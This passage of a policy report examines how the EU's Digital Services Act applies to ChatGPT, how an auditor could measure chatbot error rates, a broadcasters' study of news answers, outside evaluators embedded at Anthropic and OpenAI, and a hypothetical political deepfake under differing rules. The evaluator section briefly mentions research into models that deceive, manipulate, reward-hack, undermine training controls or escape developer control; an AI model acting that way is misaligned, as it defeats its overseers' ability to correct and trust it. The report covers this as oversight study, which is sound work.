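It is unclear how far the new duties extend beyond search. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. That term is also important in the dispute over Grok.

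A narrow reading might exclude more than half of ChatGPT queries from the duties, since Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share that use search. Because ChatGPT triggers searches automatically, a user could receive one answer that the rules cover and another that they don't in the same conversation, without noticing the difference. This is a good practical reason to assess both kinds of answer.

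Another open question is how the rules apply to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which paying users add their own instructions and files and which they can list publicly. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs make ChatGPT partly an online platform. If they are right, Articles 20 to 22 already apply to custom GPTs, because those articles cover all online platforms except those run by small companies. A trusted flagger could then report a custom GPT designed to write fraudulent messages, and if it were removed, its maker could challenge the decision before a dispute body.

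OpenAI could argue that the directory of custom GPTs is a "minor and purely ancillary feature", which the DSA's definition of a platform excludes. Even if that argument failed, the ruling would cover the custom GPTs users had made, not ChatGPT's own answers.

The duty to accept notices depends on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, one that stores information its users provide. Lorente and Gardhouse say it is, because it stores prompts and custom GPTs, but they accept that its answers don't meet the definition. The DSA's definition of content moderation also covers only information that users provide. OpenAI's public moderation reports could therefore comply with the law and still contain little about false answers or refusals.

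Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* notes that the Commission also has to develop new expertise and methods for supervising such a service. In *EU tar kontrollen över AI med DSA*, a commentary for a Swedish internet freedom group, Alexandersson (2026) doubts that notices and appeals can work for answers that a model generates on the spot. He also fears that vague duties will push OpenAI towards cautious, watered-down answers. This is plausible, and an audit that counted only harmful answers would make it more likely.

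### Why a screenshot is not enough

A notice under Article 16 has to give the exact location of the illegal item, such as a web address. A private chatbot answer has no address that an outsider can open. Only the ChatGPT user who had the conversation can create a link to it, and a person defamed in the answer may never learn of it. A screenshot can show the answer without a link, but it is easy to fake.

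Repeating a question may not help a reviewer check a chatbot's earlier answer, because a correct second answer doesn't show that the first was correct. A language model chooses each word or part of a word partly at random from several likely ones, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. The answer can also change because the web pages it draws on have changed, ChatGPT has stored something about the user, or OpenAI has updated the model.

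A platform can delete its copy of a deepfake, but deleting a ChatGPT conversation that contains a mistake doesn't change the model, which may repeat the mistake to other users. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to change the model, its instructions or its filters, and someone would then have to check that the change had worked and hadn't caused new errors.

### How an auditor could measure the error rate

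Suppose an auditor wants to know how often ChatGPT gives wrong information about how to vote. She writes 200 questions that voters might ask, in several languages, and takes the correct answers from the election authorities. She asks ChatGPT each question ten times, using new accounts. She uses the ordinary app because the version for software developers may behave differently, and she records the date, country, settings and model.

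Repeated runs catch mistakes that appear only sometimes. If ChatGPT gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time. Ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and 30 runs only about 4%.

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one, however, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If 10% of the 2,000 answers were wrong and all of them were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers would provide only as much information as about 364 independent ones (2,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the margin would grow to about 3.1 points.

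The auditor also has to write the scoring rules before she sees any answers. A wrong deadline might count as a serious error, and a correct deadline without a source as a minor one. Refusals need their own category, because a chatbot that refused every question would make no mistakes. Suppose that in 2,000 attempts ChatGPT declines to answer 400 times and is wrong 160 times. The error rate is 8% of all attempts but 10% of the answers it gave. The auditor should publish both figures along with the refusal rate, so that readers could see if errors fell the next year only because refusals had doubled. This would also test Alexandersson's prediction.

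At least two people should score each answer without knowing which company's chatbot wrote it or how the other person scored it. Even high agreement between them can be largely due to chance. If each rater marks 10% of answers as wrong, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance alone, mostly on ones they both mark correct. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If the raters actually agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a result that low, the auditor should clarify the rules and have the answers scored again.

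An outsider could do all of this without OpenAI's help. An auditor with access to the company's data can also find out which questions people ask. That matters because a 1% error rate on a question that a million people ask means 10,000 wrong answers, which does more harm than a 50% error rate on a question nobody asks. The auditor could draw a random sample of real conversations after OpenAI removed names and other personal details. Some conversations would still reveal who wrote them, so few people should see the sample. She would also have to work quickly, since ChatGPT keeps "temporary" chats for only 30 days.

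The auditor should keep some of the questions secret so that the company can't prepare its chatbot for them. It can publish the rest with the scoring rules so that others can repeat the test. All this is far more demanding than most of the checks in the first DSA audits.

### What broadcasters found in news answers

Journalists have already used part of this method. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the EBU and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries scored more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers were in 14 languages and came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The criteria included accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, and context.

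| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy, such as invented or outdated details | 20% |

An entirely correct answer could count toward the 45% if it credited the wrong source, so the accuracy figure is a better guide to how often these products misinformed people. That figure is still high, at one answer in five.

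Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. This raised the overall figure a good deal. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in an average of about 35% of theirs.

The broadcasters were judging competitors, since people who get their news from a chatbot may stop visiting the broadcasters' own sites. The EBU also used the results to press regulators for stricter enforcement. The study gave all the newsrooms the same core questions and criteria, which limited the influence of any one newsroom, and it published examples that readers could judge for themselves. But the scorers all worked for public broadcasters, so the common rules could not remove their shared interest.

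That interest is most likely to have affected the scores for sourcing, since broadcasters want chatbots to credit them properly and send readers to their sites. It matters less for accuracy, because anyone can check whether a law has changed or a politician has left office. General hostility to AI can't easily explain why Gemini did so much worse than its three rivals. Broadcasters also have an advantage as judges, because they know what their own reports said.

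A repeat of the study could reduce the conflict of interest by having academics or fact-checkers score a random sample of the same answers. If they found far fewer problems than the journalists did, readers would know how much to discount the results. The organisers could also mix in answers written by people, without telling the scorers, to see whether the journalists fault them as often.

The study covers only news, so its rates don't apply to questions about health or the law. It describes products as they were in 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind them. The method is still useful because the broadcasters needed no data or permission from OpenAI or Google, and the same questions and criteria can be reused to check whether a newer model does better.

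### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that a list of questions would not reveal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

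| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | On site, within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
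| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially | The assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods |

METR's staff at Anthropic have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic compares the METR team to examiners who work permanently inside a bank, although those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

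The OpenAI assignments are narrower. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to constrain their behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded.

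NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four organisations credible and their investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He also says the deals fall short of Altman's promise, and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

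Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers might take a finding of no problems to mean that the evaluators had looked everywhere. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also calls for some caution. The two organisations have jointly tested OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour. Apollo may now be judging models trained with methods it helped to examine, and that experience makes it better informed but less detached.

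Redaction has already mattered at Anthropic. The French technology site Clubic presented the deal as preventing the company from silencing its evaluators (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

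METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, which is much better than a report with undisclosed cuts. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

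Payment raises the same concern as in the DSA's audits. Anthropic's rule against financial dependence could still allow a fee if the evaluator could manage without it. Readers could judge whether an evaluator was dependent if it published what share of its income came from the company, counting free computing power. The company also chose its evaluators in both deals. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is a weakness even when evaluators are honest and competent.

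These deals mainly concern model safety, such as whether an AI system deceives its developers or escapes their control. They won't show how often ChatGPT invents a criminal record or gives the wrong voting deadline. Research on manipulation may be relevant to everyday conversations, but a model that follows its developers' instructions can still get a date wrong. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. For everyday answers, repeatable tests are more urgent than access, because anyone can gather much of the evidence by asking the chatbot questions.

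ChatGPT's DSA auditor will be able to test ChatGPT with its own questions, compare the results with OpenAI's internal error rates, and check whether the company corrected the mistakes it already knew about. The auditor's access won't depend on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. But OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, and the DSA does not specify how many answers the auditor must test.

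## One political deepfake under different rules

A deepfake on a large platform can have several outside reviewers, each with a different standard, while a wrong chatbot answer may have none. Suppose an anonymous account posts an AI-generated video in which an EU country's finance minister announces a one-fifth cut to pensions that she never proposed. The video looks real, has no label and appears on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, where people in Denmark, France, Italy and the UK watch it. The reviewers would disagree about what should happen to the video even if they all agreed that it was fake.

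### Is it illegal?

A trusted flagger can report the video only if it breaks EU or national law. The UK is outside the DSA and has its own rules.

| Country | Most relevant rule | In force? | The pension video |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Bans publishing AI-generated images or words of a person without consent, unless the use of AI is obvious or stated | Since May 2024 | Probably illegal |
| Italy | Bans causing someone unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI fakes of them without consent | Since October 2025 | Illegal if it harmed her unjustly |
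| Denmark | Would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person without consent, with an exception for satire | No, still a bill | Probably illegal if the bill passes |
| UK | Bans sending information known to be false with intent to cause psychological or physical harm | Since January 2024 | Probably legal |

Article 226-8 of the French penal code fits the video most closely. A flagger would not have to show that the minister was harmed. The penalty for publishing online is up to two years in prison and a €45,000 fine. But a clear label would make the video legal under this rule.

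Italy's offence, added to its penal code by Law 132 of 2025, carries one to five years in prison. The flagger would have to explain how the video unjustly harmed the minister. Damage to her reputation might be enough, although a false pension announcement arguably does more harm to the pensioners who believe it.

Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the Danish bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill still appeared to be before parliament in early December. Stampe mentioned Karsten Hønge, a left-wing politician whose likeness people had misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

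The bill grew out of a party agreement set out in the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025). Under that agreement, people who share digital imitations of people's personal characteristics would not face fines or prison, though they might have to pay compensation. The main aim was to make the imitations illegal content, so that anyone could use the DSA to get them removed and regulators could fine platforms that ignored notices.

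The exception for satire is harder to apply. An earlier draft exempted imitations that are mainly satire, parody or criticism of those in power, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests (IP Helpdesk (2026)). The October bill keeps a similar exception, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Justitia, a Danish think tank, worried that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", and a member of parliament raised this concern with the government in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*.

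If the account called the pension video satire, a Danish flagger would have to judge whether satire was its main purpose, and then whether false news of a pension cut seriously endangers anyone. Stampe says the courts will have to draw the line and admits this will be difficult. A court would also take far longer to rule than the video would take to reach its audience.

National rules also have limited reach. The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledges that content removed in Denmark may remain visible in other countries.

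### Does it break the platform's rules?

Appeals Centre Europe would assess the video against the platform's own policy, not national law. The three platforms' policies differ about as much as the national laws do.

TikTok's May 2024 guidelines banned misleading AI-generated videos of public figures taking a position on a political issue, even if the videos were labelled. The pension video fits that description. In 2026, the Appeals Centre relied on TikTok's AI policy when it ruled against the fake newsreader video, so it would probably rule against this one too.

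YouTube began requiring uploaders in March 2024 to disclose realistic AI-generated content, such as a real person appearing to say something they never said. Its misinformation policy at that time banned manipulated videos only if they posed a serious risk of "egregious harm", and a false pension announcement might not qualify. The minister herself could ask YouTube to remove the video, because since mid-2024 it has accepted such requests from people whose face or voice has been copied with AI. YouTube said it would consider whether the person was a public figure and whether the video was parody. It might therefore remove the video at her request after leaving it up when a voter reported it.

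Meta would probably leave the video on Facebook, as it did with the deepfake of the Scottish councillor. Meta's policy staff could add a High Risk AI label. If they didn't, it is unclear whether a user could take the missing label to a dispute body, because the DSA lets users dispute decisions about removal, visibility, accounts and payments but does not mention labels.

The Oversight Board would apply Meta's rules and international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. These tests favour a label over removal, in line with the majority's reasoning in the councillor's case. But members disagreed in that case, so a different group of five might decide the pension case differently.

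Like User Rights, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) rules on whether content is illegal. It is certified in Ireland, opened on 8 September and covers deepfakes. A French user could ask such a body to apply French law to a Facebook post that the Appeals Centre would leave alone. A British viewer could use none of these bodies, because only people located or established in the EU have the right to bring a dispute.

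An authority enforcing the AI Act would look at who made and published the video, since the duty to disclose a deepfake would cover a paid political consultant but not a hobbyist. A DSA auditor would treat the video only as a test of the platform's system, which could work well overall and still miss this video.

| Reviewer | Question | Likely answer | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted flagger in France | Is the video illegal? | Yes | TikTok, YouTube and Facebook each decide whether to block it |
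| Appeals Centre, on TikTok | Does it break TikTok's policy? | Yes | Non-binding ruling for removal |
| Appeals Centre, on YouTube | Does it break YouTube's policy? | Only the disclosure rule, unless the risk of harm is serious | Video probably stays up |
| Appeals Centre, on Facebook | Does it break Meta's policy? | Not one that requires removal | Video stays up |
| Oversight Board, on Facebook | What do Meta's rules and human rights law require? | A prominent label | Binding order to label it |
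| AI Act authority | Did anyone fail to mark or disclose it? | Depends on the generator and on who published it | Possible fine |
| DSA auditor | Does the platform's system for handling deepfakes work? | One video can't show this | Recommendations to the platform |

If the account added "Made with AI" in large letters across the picture, the label would satisfy the French rule and the AI Act's disclosure duty, and remove most of Meta's reason to add its own. TikTok's 2024 policy would still ban the video if it misled people. The Danish bill depends on consent, so a label alone might not make the video legal under it.

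### When reviewers disagree

No one is responsible for reconciling these answers. The DSA doesn't require a dispute body to follow another body's rulings or the Oversight Board's, and provides no appeal from one dispute body to another. A court can settle whether the video is illegal in the court's country, but its ruling doesn't determine how the Appeals Centre should interpret TikTok's policy.

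A platform can refuse a dispute that another body has already resolved, but only if the content and grounds are the same. The grounds would differ if the minister told User Rights that the TikTok video is illegal and a viewer told the Appeals Centre that it breaks TikTok's policy. A copy on Facebook would be a separate dispute. Two viewers could also take the same policy argument to different bodies before either body had ruled.

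Only the platform can see when the same content has gone to several bodies, according to the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). The network, an association of dispute bodies, wants platforms to flag duplicates and prove them. This is practical, but it also lets the platform choose which repeat disputes to take part in. TikTok could refuse a second dispute on the same grounds if it liked the first ruling, or take part in the hope of a better one if it didn't.

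Conflicting rulings would also leave the decision to the platform. If one body told TikTok to remove the pension video and another accepted it as satire, TikTok could follow whichever ruling it preferred and say that it had respected an independent decision. The ODS Network argues that platforms should carry out well-reasoned rulings unless they have a compelling reason not to, such as a clear error or a conflicting legal duty, and that disagreement is not enough. Its paper does not explain what a platform should do when two well-reasoned rulings conflict.

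Platforms sometimes argue that there is nothing left to review. In one example from the network, a user posted about the merits of an election candidate on 25 November. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. When the user went to a dispute body, the platform refused to take part because the restriction had ended. Some platforms make the same argument about Instagram stories and other posts that disappear automatically. A deepfake posted as a story the day before an election could therefore escape review.

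The network says the decision itself creates the right to a review, even if the post or restriction no longer exists. This is convincing because platforms could otherwise avoid scrutiny by keeping restrictions short. A late ruling could also remove a strike that counts towards suspending the user's account, but it couldn't restore the lost week of campaigning. These examples concern moderation in general and come from dispute bodies, which earn fees from the cases they accept.

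### Is it better to have one standard?

Having several standards limits the damage that any one mistake can do. If Denmark's exception for satire turns out to be too narrow, it will harm satirists only in Denmark, and other parliaments can learn from the result before copying the exception. A single European body with the final word on political deepfakes would be more predictable, but it would also be the obvious target for any government that wanted to control political speech.

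The burden falls on people who have to deal with all the rules at once. A satirist who uploads one clip to three platforms can't easily know which of them will leave it up. The minister would have to report it three times, under three policies, and perhaps again in each country where it was illegal. She has staff to do this, but a local councillor may not.

Companies can also take advantage of the differences. Users choose the dispute body, but companies decide which of its rulings to carry out. Companies choose their own DSA auditors, who have reached different conclusions about similar systems.

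Some of these differences are easier to defend than others. The elected parliaments of Denmark and France may disagree about when a fake video should be illegal, and TikTok and Facebook may set different rules for their users, within the law. It is much harder to justify two dispute bodies interpreting the same sentence of TikTok's policy differently for the same video. Nobody chose that difference and the user can't predict it, so efforts at consistency should start there.

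### The best-practice talks of 2026

In *Practical Considerations for Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement (ODS) under Article 21*, published in February 2024, Hughes called for consistent standards. He was still running the Oversight Board's administration at the time. According to Appeals Centre Europe, dispute bodies later founded the ODS Network, partly to share best practices and align technical standards. The network had ten members by May 2026. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) counted eleven certified bodies in September.

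The network has been negotiating with the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which represents platforms in the talks. Most platforms now accept that users may go to a dispute body without first complaining to the platform. In April 2026 the two sides exchanged drafts on what information each should supply and on reference numbers for disputed decisions.

Other talks have stalled, and the network has asked regulators to step in. It wants platforms to send the original video, unaltered, with its caption and description. The description could decide the case of the pension video, because the word "satire" might appear only there. Platforms have hesitated to share such context, citing uncertainty about data protection law.

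Some platforms also class impersonation as "behaviour" and say users therefore can't dispute decisions about it. If the pension video came from an account posing as the minister's, Facebook could suspend the account for impersonation and refuse to let a dispute body review the decision. The network replies that people impersonate others by sharing names, pictures and posts, all of which are information under the DSA. It says platforms' broad use of "behaviour" has already excluded thousands of cases of all kinds.

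The fees may also affect consistency. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fee system rewards quantity over quality because platforms pay whether or not the user wins. They call for an empirical study. Sullivan is not neutral, since he has led the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, whose members pay these fees. Still, a body paid per case has little financial reason to spend an extra day checking how others ruled on a similar deepfake.

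Regulators have several ways to help. Article 21, as reproduced by Prighter, requires national coordinators to report on their dispute bodies every two years and identify best practices. Eder and colleagues also mention a working group within the European Board for Digital Services. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* outlines possible measures for fixing problems with the system. The Commission has also consulted on new election guidelines that take account of generative AI (European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). These guidelines could make the handling of political deepfakes more consistent across platforms, but they would not set out how dispute bodies should rule.

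The network's proposals are almost entirely about procedure, so two bodies could receive the same video, caption and description and still disagree about whether it was satire. User Rights already publishes anonymised decisions, and the other bodies could add theirs to a shared, searchable collection. A body that departed from an earlier ruling on the same policy could then explain why. The collection would bind no one, but a satirist could consult it before posting, and a regulator could see which rulings a platform chose to follow.
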